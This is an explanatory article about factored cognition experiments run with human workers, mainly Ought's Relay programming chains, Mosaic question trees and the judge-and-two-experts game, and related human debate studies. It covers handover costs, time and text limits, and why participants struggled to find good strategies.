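# How participants behaved in factored cognition experiments with human workers

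## What the experiments ask participants to do

Factored cognition means splitting a complex cognitive task into small parts, each of which someone can solve without knowing the whole. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Much of the early work, from 2018 to 2020, involved no AI system. Researchers gave each of many people a fragment of a problem and collected their responses. Most of these experiments came from Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. OpenAI ran related ones in 2019, and other researchers have since continued one branch of the work, in which people judge debates.

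For example, one of Ought's datasets includes the question of how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. Ought breaks this into two subquestions, the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, and an instruction to divide the first by the second. Three people can share the work. One finds the frog's volume, another finds the cell's volume, and the third divides the two numbers without looking up anything about frogs or cells.

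The protocol is the set of rules for what each participant sees, may do and must return. A step is a single piece of work given to one participant. In Mosaic, the web app Ought built for these experiments, each step appears in a workspace, which is a screen with one question. The participant may ask subquestions there and returns an answer.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Factored cognition comes in two forms, which Ought illustrates with a grammar exercise. In factored generation, participants break down the task of producing an answer. One participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, they break down the task of checking answers that someone else produced. For the same exercise, a participant would see two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and pick the better one.

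The two forms give participants very different amounts of freedom. A participant asked to list nouns can return half a list or complain about the question. If the task is to choose between "dog" and "cat", the participant can only return one of those two words, and the answer doesn't show whether they thought about it or chose at random.

Ought first asked participants to generate answers, then switched to having them evaluate answers in March 2019. One reason was that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Generation also required extremely large trees of questions and subquestions for any task of interest, and where experts could already produce good answers, Ought saw little point in reproducing their skill through many small subtasks.

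Ought's June 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* uses the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. Two experts offer rival lists of factors to consider, one beginning with fraud and mutations, the other with appearance and effectiveness. The person can't tell which list is better, but can find out which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and which the latest clinical trial mentions, because anyone can check those answers by reading the sources. This information makes it feasible to choose between the lists.

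The judge in these experiments is a participant with limited information who must choose between answers or rate a claim. In Ought's 2019 game, the judge might have to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few to take in the review. Two experts had the whole text. The honest expert argued for the right answer, and the malicious expert argued for a wrong but plausible one. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question opened a new round in which a different judge chose between two expert answers to it. Each branch of questions ended when a judge decided without asking anything further. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and location of quotations from the text.

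Whether a participant has departed from the task depends on the protocol, not on everyday standards of honesty. A malicious expert who misleads the judge is doing the assigned task.

Experiments differed in how much of an argument the judge saw. Ought (2020), a report by William Saunders and colleagues, used claim trees, in which an expert lays out an argument as a main claim, subclaims that support it, and quotations that support the subclaims. The judge saw one step at a time, without the rest of the tree, and rated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. In a debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before naming a winner.

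### Why people did work intended for machines

Machine learning could not do this work in 2019. Ought fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on people's breakdowns of estimation questions like the one about the frog, and the model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time.

Participants were also meant to supply the training data. Training a machine to deliberate requires a record of deliberation, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* argues that the only concrete way to get one is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model then imitates those actions, and applying the model repeatedly scales them up. The model would copy whatever the participants did, including any habits nobody asked for, such as skimming.

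The experiments are based on a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can use up to 100 assistants. Each assistant is a fast copy of that person, with 15 minutes and 100 further copies of its own, and so on. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named such a tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". His training scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, approximates the tree in stages. A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks, the person then hands subtasks to that model, a second model learns to imitate the two working together, and the cycle repeats.

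Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's human debates, gave the reason for trusting such a tree in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. The claim is that HCH gives aligned answers because it consists entirely of humans who are trying to give a good answer. In the thought experiment, the copies are by definition as capable and motivated as the person who asks, but recruited strangers may be less capable or less motivated.

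In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made the general case for experiments with people. They argued that if AI systems learn values from people's answers, the quality of those answers matters, and it depends on human reasoning and bias, which only experiments on humans can measure. In their view, these experiments did not need to wait until machines could argue in natural language, because people could play the machines' role. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction, except that the experimenters would not keep the replacement secret.

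Irving and Askell concentrated on debate, in which two debaters defend different answers and a human judge picks the winner. They expected debate to help a strong judge, who can follow arguments he or she could never have devised, but thought a weak judge may fall for more convincing errors. They guessed that debate works when the judge's ability is above some threshold, but did not know whether people are above it. They wanted experiments to test whether the honest debater wins for a given task and judge. Picking debaters at random would not settle this, since practised debaters might learn to lie successfully.

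Using people in place of AI systems creates a problem, because people who lie give themselves away in ways that an AI system might not. In a prototype by Irving and Askell, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. If the judge made both debaters spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible, the honest one would win, because human liars struggle to invent details quickly. That result would teach researchers little about supervising AI systems.

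Participants at different places in a tree must not know the rest of it, so a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 different people, as Barnes told Filan. A debate follows one path down the tree, so it needs only two debaters and a judge. As of July 2018, Ought had run only informal trials with a single user, who did every step and so remembered the others. It planned experiments with several people partly to learn how much harder the work becomes when participants are truly isolated.

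When the participant pool is too small, participants may learn about other parts of the task that the protocol meant to hide, which is called contamination. In the claim-tree experiment, many judges rated several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to schedule around this, asked participants whether they already knew too much, and excluded their judgements if they said yes. These exclusions relied on participants to report accurately what they knew.

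The original reason for using people has since weakened. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate and kept people as judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which a model was also the judge.

### Four ways to depart from a step

Suppose a participant asked for the volume of a frog's cell gives a figure ten times too large, making the final cell count ten times too small. This error could have several causes.

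The participant may have misunderstood the step and looked up the volume of an egg cell. They may have understood it but carelessly misplaced a decimal point. They may have lost interest and typed any number that would get them past the screen. Or they may have decided that data on frog cells are unreliable and given a well-documented figure for another animal, thinking it would serve the question better. This last case is substitution of judgement, which means answering by one's own opinion, knowledge or criterion where the protocol asks for something else. Participants can do this even when they are paying full attention and have good intentions.

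In every case, the person doing the division receives one wrong number, and an experimenter who collected only answers has no more information than that. A wrong result also doesn't prove that anyone departed from a step. A frog's body contains fluid and mineral as well as cells, so dividing its volume by the volume of a cell gives too high a count even when all three participants follow their steps correctly.

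The cause of a mistake matters because different causes need different remedies. Clearer instructions help someone who misread the question, but not someone who has given up. Ought responded to avoidable mistakes with ensembling, which means giving the same step to several people and combining their answers by a fixed rule. This works well when the mistakes are independent. If each of three people gets a two-way choice wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%. Voting doesn't correct the error if all three share a misreading, or the same opinion about what the question ought to have been. Irving and Askell use Condorcet's jury theorem to give a similar warning that majority voting strengthens judgements that are slightly good and worsens those that are slightly bad.

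Judges in the claim-tree experiment wrote an explanation with each rating. The ratings varied widely, and Ought took this as a sign that the task was not clear enough to participants. That is plausible, but hurried judges or careful judges with different standards of evidence would produce a similar spread. In the relay experiments, where participants took turns at a programming puzzle, skill varied so much that Ought found it hard to tell whether failures came from splitting the work.

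### The main experiments

OpenAI ran debates with human players in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as getting correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluator is not an expert. Most later debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues used it in 2022 for debates of one and two turns. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues recruited competitive debaters from New York University. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the most recent experiment with human judges.

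| Date | Experiment and task | People and amount of work | What each person saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 | Relay, Ought: mathematical programming puzzles, ten minutes each in turn | 98 sign-ups, 281 attempts, about 47 hours | The puzzle and earlier participants' notes and code |
| Late 2018 | Question trees, Ought: mostly school-test reading questions | Seven one-hour sessions of 7–10 people, about 50 hours including discussion | One workspace at a time, generally for 90 seconds |
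| 2019 | Judge and two experts, Ought: questions about a text | 22 people and 195 assignments in one very large tree | Judge: at most 650 characters. Experts: the whole text |
| July–December 2019 | Debates, Barnes and colleagues: physics problems | Debaters who knew more physics, judges from the piecework site Mechanical Turk | Judge: the debate |
| Published January 2020 | Claim trees, Ought: claims about film reviews | 2,722 judgements on 49 trees | Judge: one step at a time. Experts: the whole review |
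| 2023 | Debates, Michael and colleagues: questions about stories | University debaters, human judges | Judge: the debate and short excerpts. Debaters: the story |
| 2024 | Debates, Khan and colleagues: questions about long texts | 30 human judges, language models as debaters | Judge: question, answers and a transcript of at most 900 words |
| October 2026 | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Human judges and weaker models, some judging in groups | Judge: the question, then the debate |

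Most of the work before 2022 was exploratory. Ought wrote that its 2018 experiments served to refine its apps, strategies and choice of questions, and were not meant as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for having people pretend to be the models and then changing the rules. The later debate studies are more formal, but they mainly measure how often the judge reaches the right answer.

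Few of these experiments measured participants' behaviour directly, for instance by counting how often someone skimmed a text or answered a different question from the one shown. The closest thing in the claim-tree report is a tally Ought made afterwards by reading the misjudged trees and assigning reasons for the errors. For the question trees, Ought kept a feedback document from each of the seven sessions, in which participants discussed strategy and what had gone wrong.

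## Taking over a stranger's unfinished work

In Relay, an Ought experiment that ran from September to November 2018, participants took ten-minute turns at a programming puzzle. The protocol was very loose, and unlike in the question trees, participants didn't have to ask subquestions. Ought wanted to see which methods people would come up with if the time limit was the only thing making them share the work.

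Buck Shlegeris had proposed the idea as a game in which players would pass a long email from one to the next. He imagined that early players would list possible approaches and keep a stack of jobs at the top of the email, such as looking into one approach and summarising how promising it was. He wondered how much the length of a turn would matter, since the game seemed impossible to him with ten-second turns but much easier with two-week turns. Ought gave everybody ten minutes, so its results don't show how much turn length matters.

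### Ten minutes each

Ben Goldhaber built the web app and ran the experiment. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. The first participant received a puzzle, a Google document for notes, and a code editor. The next participant got the document and the code as the first had left them, and so on down the chain. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which Project Euler checks automatically.

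One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are more than 190 million, so listing them all is inefficient. It is better to define *p*(*n*, *k*) as the number of ways to make *n* from positive integers no larger than *k*. Each sum either contains *k* or doesn't, so *p*(*n*, *k*) = *p*(*n* − *k*, *k*) + *p*(*n*, *k* − 1), and the answer is *p*(100, 99). Finding this rule takes much more insight than turning it into code. One participant could write down the rule and another could program it without knowing what it was for.

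In Relay, participants could see the whole puzzle and everything earlier participants had written, but they had little time to take it in. Ought estimated that a participant working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle, and that just understanding a complex one could take ten minutes. Most participants would therefore have to work on smaller tasks that an earlier participant had set up.

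Ought reported 98 sign-ups and 47 hours of work in December 2018, and 103 programmers and 48 hours in its 2020 write-up. In both accounts, participants solved four of 40 problems. The 47 hours are probably an upper limit, because the 281 attempts would have taken almost exactly that long if each had lasted the full ten minutes.

The low success rate of four out of 40 may partly reflect how little time each puzzle got. The average puzzle got seven turns, or 70 minutes in total, while a single person might have needed 90. Fifteen of the puzzles got at most four turns. Many of these chains could have run out of participants before reaching an answer even if no time had been lost at handovers.

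### Reading somebody else's notes

One participant later described the turns from memory. On some problems, the participant could quickly understand the puzzle, follow the solution so far and add to it. On others, the participant opened a ten-page document of everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the earlier attempts took the full ten minutes, leaving no time even to restate the problem more simply.

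After a turn like that, the next person has the same ten pages to read in the same ten minutes, and the work stalls until somebody stops reading and either shortens the notes or guesses what to do. The participant also recalled feeling a lot of pressure from the time limit and from working with other people.

Turns went best when there was already a clear next step. One puzzle about prime numbers needed code that could quickly check whether a number is prime. The participant could write this in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Other work was harder to separate. Finding a bug, for instance, often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code.

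This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with a more formal comparison. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) presents a system that gives developers one function at a time, with a description of what it should do. They identify a behaviour the function needs, write a test for it and implement it. Twenty-eight developers worked either on these prepared microtasks or on ordinary programming tasks. The microtasks reduced the time developers needed to get started and increased both code quality and individual productivity. So splitting up programming work doesn't have to slow it down, at least when the pieces are prepared in advance.

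Someone has to prepare the microtasks, though. When the system's developer tried it on a real project at the telecommunications company NTT, having dedicated people manage the microtasks proved valuable. Nobody in Relay had that job, so participants who wanted to leave the next person a well-defined task had to spend part of their own ten minutes preparing it.

### Prize Strings, a blancmange and a bug

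On a puzzle called Prize Strings, participants quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer in three attempts. The task is to count the 30-day attendance records that would win a school prize, which a pupil loses by being late more than once or absent three days in a row. A program that builds the records day by day only has to track whether the pupil has been late and how many consecutive absences the record ends with. Newcomers therefore have little to catch up on, which may be why the handovers went well.

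The Project Euler problem A Scoop of Blancmange got 13 attempts and counts as unsolved. It asks for the area, to eight decimal places, that is both inside a given circle and under the jagged blancmange curve. The participants' answer was off by 0.00000001, one unit in the last place. The site only marks answers right or wrong, so nobody could tell from its response how close they were. I'd be wrong to treat this chain like one that made no progress when judging whether strangers can build on each other's work.

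Empty Chairs went unsolved too, although seven people made significant progress by improving a largely mathematical solution turn by turn.

The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 participants. The puzzle asks how many numbers below 10⁴⁰ contain all ten digits and have neighbouring digits that always differ by one. The participants' code used ten true-or-false entries to record which digits a number already contained. One line wrongly set the entry for the number's first digit to "False", so the program would miss any number whose first digit never appears again.

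The line with the bug was still in the code when the last participant finished. At ten minutes each, 41 people had spent almost seven hours on a puzzle that Ought expected to take one person 90 minutes at most, so a shortage of turns can't explain the failure. Ought thought the bug had probably contributed to the failure, and that the code was too large and complex for people to find the mistake in ten minutes.

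A small test could have exposed the bug. Only one number with ten digits or fewer, 9876543210, meets the puzzle's conditions. Its first digit appears only once, so a program with this bug and no others would count zero such numbers instead of one. But someone would have had to think of running that test and to suspect code that many people before them had apparently accepted. Ought noted that participants working with strangers found it hard to be confident that the earlier work was free of bugs, and that people did sometimes introduce them. Checking the inherited code used up a turn, and the next stranger had little reason to trust the check.

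### Own progress or the next person's turn

Ought reported that a group did well when its members made small contributions and improved the situation of the next participant, instead of making as much progress on the puzzle as they could. People tended to need several attempts to get a feel for this. Goldhaber, who also took part, said that at first he would jump in, push the problem as far as he could and leave haphazard notes.

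Participants who pushed ahead didn't break the protocol, since they could use their ten minutes as they liked, and pushing ahead is a natural way to help solve a puzzle. It isn't clear that any of them put their own success above the group's. A newcomer who had never inherited a bad document may not have realised how much trouble one causes.

The app may have made this harder to learn, because initially participants who left messy work had little chance to find out how it affected the next person. Goldhaber later added a chat for discussing strategy and a way for people to see which problems they had worked on and follow what happened afterwards.

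Preparing the next turn doesn't always save time, even for the group. If someone spends a whole ten-minute turn shortening the notes, and everyone afterwards needs one minute less to read them, the group saves time only if more than ten people follow. The average puzzle in Relay got only seven turns. If the shortening saves each reader four minutes, three more participants are enough. Participants couldn't know how many people would follow them, and whoever shortened the notes would have no progress of their own to show for it.

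Ought didn't count how many participants pushed ahead or compare their chains with others, so this is an experimenter's impression. Skill also matters, since a strong programmer with an easy puzzle might do best to finish it immediately.

### The habits that emerged, and their cost

In early rounds, participants began to label their notes with square brackets and strikethrough so that others could see which parts to read and which to ignore. Ought also identified some strategies that seemed helpful. Participants could spend part of a turn planning the next one, which included simplifying the notes and restating the problem in easier terms. They could also write tests for parts of the solution and keep a list of tasks, marking which ones were ready to pick up and which still needed to be more concrete.

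All of this took time away from solving the puzzle. On Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the document became so messy that participants spent some later rounds cleaning it up and working out clear next steps. In at least one document, people wrote down a plan to have some participants only organise the notes. Explicitly assigning participants to organise might save time, because someone who expects to write code may struggle through the notes for several minutes before giving up and tidying them instead. Ought doesn't appear to have tested this.

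After watching and playing, Goldhaber wanted software that would let one participant hide everything the next didn't need, since it was hard to know where to look in a huge document. He also came to think that people should first decide what each piece of work has to return, because that makes the job simpler for whoever does it.

Ought considered its strategies reasonable but didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which were most promising. Similar habits have since become standard advice for AI agents that work on a project over many sessions. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, recommends a progress file that records the current status, finished tasks and failed approaches, which later sessions will otherwise try again. He also recommends constant testing. In his own project, an agent spent several days writing cosmology software and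 for a while tested it at only one setting, which made it much less likely to catch bugs.

Good records help only if the next worker acts on them. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes cases where AI agents repeated operations that were explicitly recorded as complete. It is unknown whether Relay participants also redid work that others had labelled as finished.

### How much did the handovers cost?

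Ought never had comparable people solve the same puzzles alone under the same conditions, so its relay experiments can't measure how relay compares with working alone. The figure of 20 to 90 minutes was an estimate. Ought concluded only that inexperienced participants were probably less efficient in relay than on their own.

Uneven skill was another problem, since some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. The 98 people who signed up made about three attempts each on average, but a smaller group did much of the work, so many of the others must have stopped before making the several attempts that Ought thought people needed. Goldhaber later said that little could be concluded about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the teams' make-up or the software could each have caused the failures. Ought moved on to small teams whose members could learn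 to work together, but then dropped Relay and continued with Mosaic.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, has since run the missing comparison with AI agents, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or a chain of eight agents played it once each, passing on a note of at most 300 characters. The chain learned less with all six language models tested. It typically finished about as well as a single agent did after four plays.

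Two further conditions show where the loss arose. Let *M* be the score of the single agent and *R* that of the ordinary chain. In a third condition, with score *F*, each new agent received the full record of all earlier games. In a fourth, with score *C*, the player still received only a 300-character note, but whoever wrote the note could consult the full record. The total loss then splits into

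*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*),

where the terms are the cost of changing the agent, of compressing the record once, and of writing each note from the previous note. On the ten games where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the scores out of five were *M* = 4.24, *F* = 4.29, *C* = 3.47 and *R* = 1.65. Changing the agent cost nothing measurable, compressing once cost 0.82 and repeated rewriting cost 1.82. Asking for better-organised notes barely helped.

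The chains also often failed to correct mistakes. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. The Pandigital Step Numbers bug persisted similarly, though in that case the participants could see the faulty line.

This difference limits how far Liu's result applies to Relay. Relay participants inherited a full document but had ten minutes to read it, whereas Liu's agents could take in the whole record before playing. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted AI coding agents partway through a task and had other agents take over. With only the unfinished code, one model needed a median of 99 actions and tool responses to finish its run. With short notes it needed 53 to 55, and with the complete log of the earlier work it needed 41. Across the experiment, though, the starting prompt with a complete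 log had a median length of 87,000 characters, which would take a person about an hour to read. Relay participants would not have had time to read the kind of handover that saved the agents the most effort.

People can do well in chains when there is less to read. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021) describes an experiment in which people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. The messages became more abstract from one player to the next, and the kinds of knowledge in them mattered to a chain's success, beyond the amount of text. According to Liu's summary, chains of eight people with two lives each improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Liu's agents may have done worse because each played a new version of the game, so they couldn't just pass on a winning route, and because many rules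 took more than one game to work out. People can also play Liu's games through a graphical interface, so researchers could run the same comparison with human chains.

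## Asking subquestions under time and text limits

In Relay, participants could read everything earlier participants had written, and reading it sometimes took their whole turn. Mosaic, Ought's app for question trees, gave each participant one question and little else. Ought ran two rounds of tree experiments. The first, in late 2018, mainly limited time, and participants generally had 90 seconds for each workspace. The second, a game in 2019, mainly limited how much participants could read, and a judge could see at most 650 characters.

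### Ninety seconds per workspace

In July 2018, Ought (2018) expected to start with about five participants and a human manager who would assign the tasks. That December, Ought (2018) reported that managing was harder than expected, so software had taken over the job. This scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly across the main questions, and held each question back until its subquestions had answers.

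Ought then ran seven online sessions, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. In six sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In the second session, for example, they worked on five questions, each with its own tree of subquestions.

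SAT passages at the time had about 500 to 750 words, which takes two or three minutes to read, so a participant with 90 seconds can't finish one and has to ask someone else for help. Suppose the question is why the narrator sells a house, with four possible reasons to choose from. The participant might ask what the narrator says about money in the second half of the passage. The person who gets this subquestion may know nothing about the house or the four reasons, so a vague question will probably get a useless answer. Wording the subquestion well takes up much of the 90 seconds.

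Ought found that the time limit made people divide the work, but that the "frantic action" it caused might make the problem harder than necessary. The limit was meant to stop anyone from solving the whole problem alone, but it also left people little time to think about how to divide it. A participant with a good plan that takes three minutes to write down will fail, and the finished tree may look the same as if they had no plan.

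Ought therefore became more optimistic about limiting text. It suggested that a workspace could take in and send out at most 400 characters, or roughly 70 words. A participant can read that in under 20 seconds and then think about it for as long as the question needs. But they can't read the whole passage, so they still have to rely on others.

The case for text limits was based on an impression, though, and Ought didn't measure the difference. It dropped the time limit in the last of the seven sessions but reported no comparison of how well people did with and without it. One session couldn't have shown whether dropping the limit helped, because some participants had had weeks of practice by then.

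### Why a ten-minute question took hours

Reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in a tree of subquestions, or 6 to 24 times as long. Ought didn't specify whether this was elapsed time or the combined working time of everyone involved. If it was elapsed time, the combined working time was even longer, since several people could work on a tree at once.

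Ought attributed the difference to overhead. Someone working alone reads the passage once and remembers it, but each participant in a tree has to understand a new question, find the relevant lines, and write an answer that makes sense to somebody who hasn't seen them. The person who asked must then work out what the answer means for the original question, and may have to ask again. At 90 seconds per workspace, one hour of work allows only 40 visits.

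Participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted because each session lasted an hour. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time, and was confident they could learn to answer SAT questions reliably. This forecast, by people who had watched the sessions, is plausible, but the sessions show only that an hour was too short.

Ought responded by adding oracles, participants with unlimited time and full background information. An oracle directly answers the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting the task works, such as those that people could clearly answer by splitting them further. Everyone else can then concentrate on the difficult subquestions. This saves a lot of work, but somebody has to decide in advance which subquestions are easy, and nobody sees any trouble that ordinary participants would have had with them.

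### When to hand time back

Each workspace in Mosaic had a time budget, and a participant who asked a subquestion could pass some of the budget along with it. This raised a question of etiquette about when to return unused time. For example, a participant given three minutes for a subquestion might see after 30 seconds that the passage probably doesn't contain the answer. They could return the remaining two and a half minutes for someone else to use or spend them looking more carefully.

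Whether it is better to keep searching or give the time back depends on how badly the other branches need it, and a participant who sees only one branch can't know that. Even with good intentions, a participant may hurt the group by continuing to search or miss the answer by giving the time back. Without an agreed rule, participants have to use their own judgement, and the people above them in the tree can't predict what they will do.

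Participants proposed norms for such cases, and Ought collected them in a strategy document that grew over several sessions. By the end of 2018, the group still did not consistently endorse or follow them. Ought didn't report how often people broke a norm or which norms they disagreed about, so it's unclear whether participants forgot the norms, rejected them or didn't have time to apply them in 90 seconds.

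In early internal experiments, Ought told participants not to use all the available time and not to open too many pointers, which are links that expand to show more text. Under such a rule, participants have to decide how much effort is too much while also trying to answer the question, and they have no obvious point at which to stop.

Ought dropped these rules to make taking part simpler. Under the new "no holds barred" arrangement, participants could do anything Mosaic allowed if it helped to solve the overall question, including using all their time and opening every pointer. Ought didn't report that participants had been breaking the old rules, so the change isn't evidence that they had. The experiment now depended less on self-control, because the software could enforce a limit that participants previously had to keep in mind. But the software couldn't determine when a participant should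 give up time for the good of the group, so norms were again needed for that.

### Questioning two experts

The 2019 game gave participants a more clearly defined job. A judge could ask up to six questions to tell the honest expert from the malicious one. The design took about six months of trial and error, according to Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, who presented it in June 2019.

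Stuhlmüller used the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The two experts have read the Wikipedia article about it, but the judge has not. One expert answers that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other answers that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it.

Both answers sound reasonable, so the judge asks for the best argument for one of them. The argument given is that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. The judge then asks how strong this argument is, and a different judge has to choose between two answers to that question. Further down the tree, somebody asks whether the programme's makers doubted that pykrete would work at scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, while the other quotes a passage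 saying that the makers built a small boat but doubted that an aircraft carrier was possible. A judge can now choose correctly without knowing anything about the war, and the result goes back up the tree.

For this to work, judges must ask questions that make the next judge's choice easier. They also need a good answer from the honest expert every time, and Ought did little to ensure they got one. It told the honest expert to read the article and be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the malicious expert to give a plausible answer that anyone who had read the whole article would recognise as wrong, and rewarded that expert for fooling the judge. When an audience member asked whether the honest expert was also rewarded, Stuhlmüller replied that for now Ought relied on "participants just doing the right thing".

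Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, says that Ought also gave malicious experts many advantages over honest ones. Human liars might not find the most effective lies, and Ought wanted to know whether the judge would be safe even from a very powerful opponent. This makes sense as a stress test, but when a judge picked the wrong answer, the cause could be a poor question, a half-hearted honest expert or the malicious expert's advantages.

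### Why good strategies did not emerge

Ought hoped that if it set the rules and gave participants feedback, they would work out for themselves which questions to ask. In *What we do and why* (2019), it concluded that this was not the most effective way to develop strategies. Participants came up with some interesting norms and tactics, but many only suited the rules of the game and the texts, which were album reviews from Pitchfork.

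Some tactics could help a judge in this game but not in a decision such as whether to have eye surgery. For example, reviewers often give their verdict at the end, and experts in the game can't lie about the wording or position of a quotation, so a judge might do well to ask for the last sentence of the review.

Ought called it understandable that participants fitted their methods to games about album reviews. It's hard to see what else they should have done, since they were asked to win. Ought wanted methods that would also work for open-ended questions in other fields, but participants could win more of these games without finding such methods.

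The other reason was that good strategies are difficult to invent, and Ought's own employees struggled too. Ought came to think that a few people needed to concentrate fully on the problem, instead of many people giving it an hour here and there, and that a background in probability and logic helped. When it advertised for participants, it had expected skill with language to matter more than skill with mathematics.

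Slow feedback may have made things worse, although Ought doesn't list it as a cause. A judge couldn't tell whether a line of questioning had worked until the tree was finished, which sometimes took weeks. By then, a participant might have worked on many other questions and have trouble remembering why they asked a particular one.

### Four ways to question the experts

Ought listed four of the strategies that had come up. It thought that none was sufficient alone, but that each could be developed into something better.

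Erol Can Akbaba's Claim Validation splits each expert's answer into separate claims. The experts then provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. This prevents a malicious expert from hiding one false statement among several true ones. But if each answer contains three claims and the judge asks about each claim separately, the judge will have used all six questions before the experts start comparing their evidence.

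In Malicious Credences, by Liam Donovan, the judge asks the experts how probable it is that each answer is the better one, which parts of each are likely to be misleading, and what evidence should most change the judge's mind. The judge can't learn much from the probabilities alone, since a malicious expert can claim to be 95% sure as easily as an honest one. But the judge may still be able to use them to find where the experts disagree, and ask the remaining questions about that.

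Paul Christiano and William Saunders proposed that the judge always ask the same question: "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two answers is better?" The judge then carries out the procedure. This takes very little inventiveness, which helps if good questions are hard to think of. But the malicious expert can recommend a procedure that favours the wrong answer. Somebody then has to choose between two procedures, which may be no easier than choosing between the original answers.

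Saunders calls the remaining idea Factored Justification, and Mati Roy calls it Factored Explanation. Each expert must set out a complete argument in a standard format at the start and break the main claim down into smaller ones. The judge's side then checks the two arguments, and the experts can't change them to suit each new question. Ought used a similar format, the claim tree, in its next experiment.

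At least two of the four strategies came from people with close ties to Ought. Saunders worked there, Christiano was on its board, and Roy helped to manage the contractors. The list is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary participants would discover by playing. It also doesn't show how well the strategies worked, because Ought didn't publish a win rate for any of them.

### The tree that did not finish

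One tree ran for more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the main question. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments in it, an average of about nine each. Ought called this an extreme example but said trees became too large by default.

The rules made a large tree of subquestions likely. If each judge asks six questions, the first two layers contain 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions, and a third would add 216. Two full layers are enough to reach the real tree's size, though it may have had a different shape.

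Waiting would have made the problem worse. The game was turn-based, and people took part remotely whenever it suited them. Suppose a question at the bottom takes one day to settle, and judges ask their questions one after another. A question one layer up then takes six days, and the main question takes 36. Experts who don't log in for a while add further delays.

It is also unclear what would make an uncertain judge stop asking questions, since another question might help with the decision and most of the extra work falls on other people. A judge who asks all six questions is being careful and following the protocol, but if everyone is equally careful, the tree of subquestions may never finish.

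The large tree also risked contamination. It had 43 questions to judge, including the main question, so some of the 22 people probably judged more than one.

Ought responded with a new version of the game, Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path to explore down the tree, and each yields to the other's answers on the other branches. With two layers and six questions per judge, this reduces the maximum from 42 subquestions to 12, because only one of the first six leads to further questions. With three layers, the maximum falls from 258 to 18.

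The new rule made the judges' work easier but gave the experts a harder decision. The experts had to identify the branch that the whole dispute depended on, and opposing experts had to agree on it. An honest expert who chose badly might have to leave a false answer unchallenged in another branch. Ought introduced the rule so that trees would finish and researchers could see whether a strategy worked, but it did not report how many trees finished afterwards.

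### Insiders and hired contractors

In 2018, Ought chose participants who knew what the research was for, because it wanted good feedback on the design more than it wanted data. Participants suggested almost all the improvements made to Mosaic in that period, and the feedback documents from the seven sessions contained many more that Ought hadn't yet implemented. Someone who understands why a workspace has a 90-second limit can point out that a different kind of limit would serve the purpose better.

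Ought hired contractors for the 2019 game at $25 an hour, including training time. It hoped they would work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because it expected them to need time to get good at the game. So many people applied that Ought temporarily took down the advertisement. By October, according to *Progress update October 2019*, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of more than 150 hours a week, three times the hours worked in all seven 2018 sessions together.

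It also comes to only about two and a half hours per person, half the minimum Ought had asked for. The average may be misleading, because a few people could have worked long hours while others had almost stopped. Ought didn't publish how the hours were distributed or how many contractors left. This matters for the failure to find good strategies, because Ought came to think the job was unsuitable for many people working occasionally.

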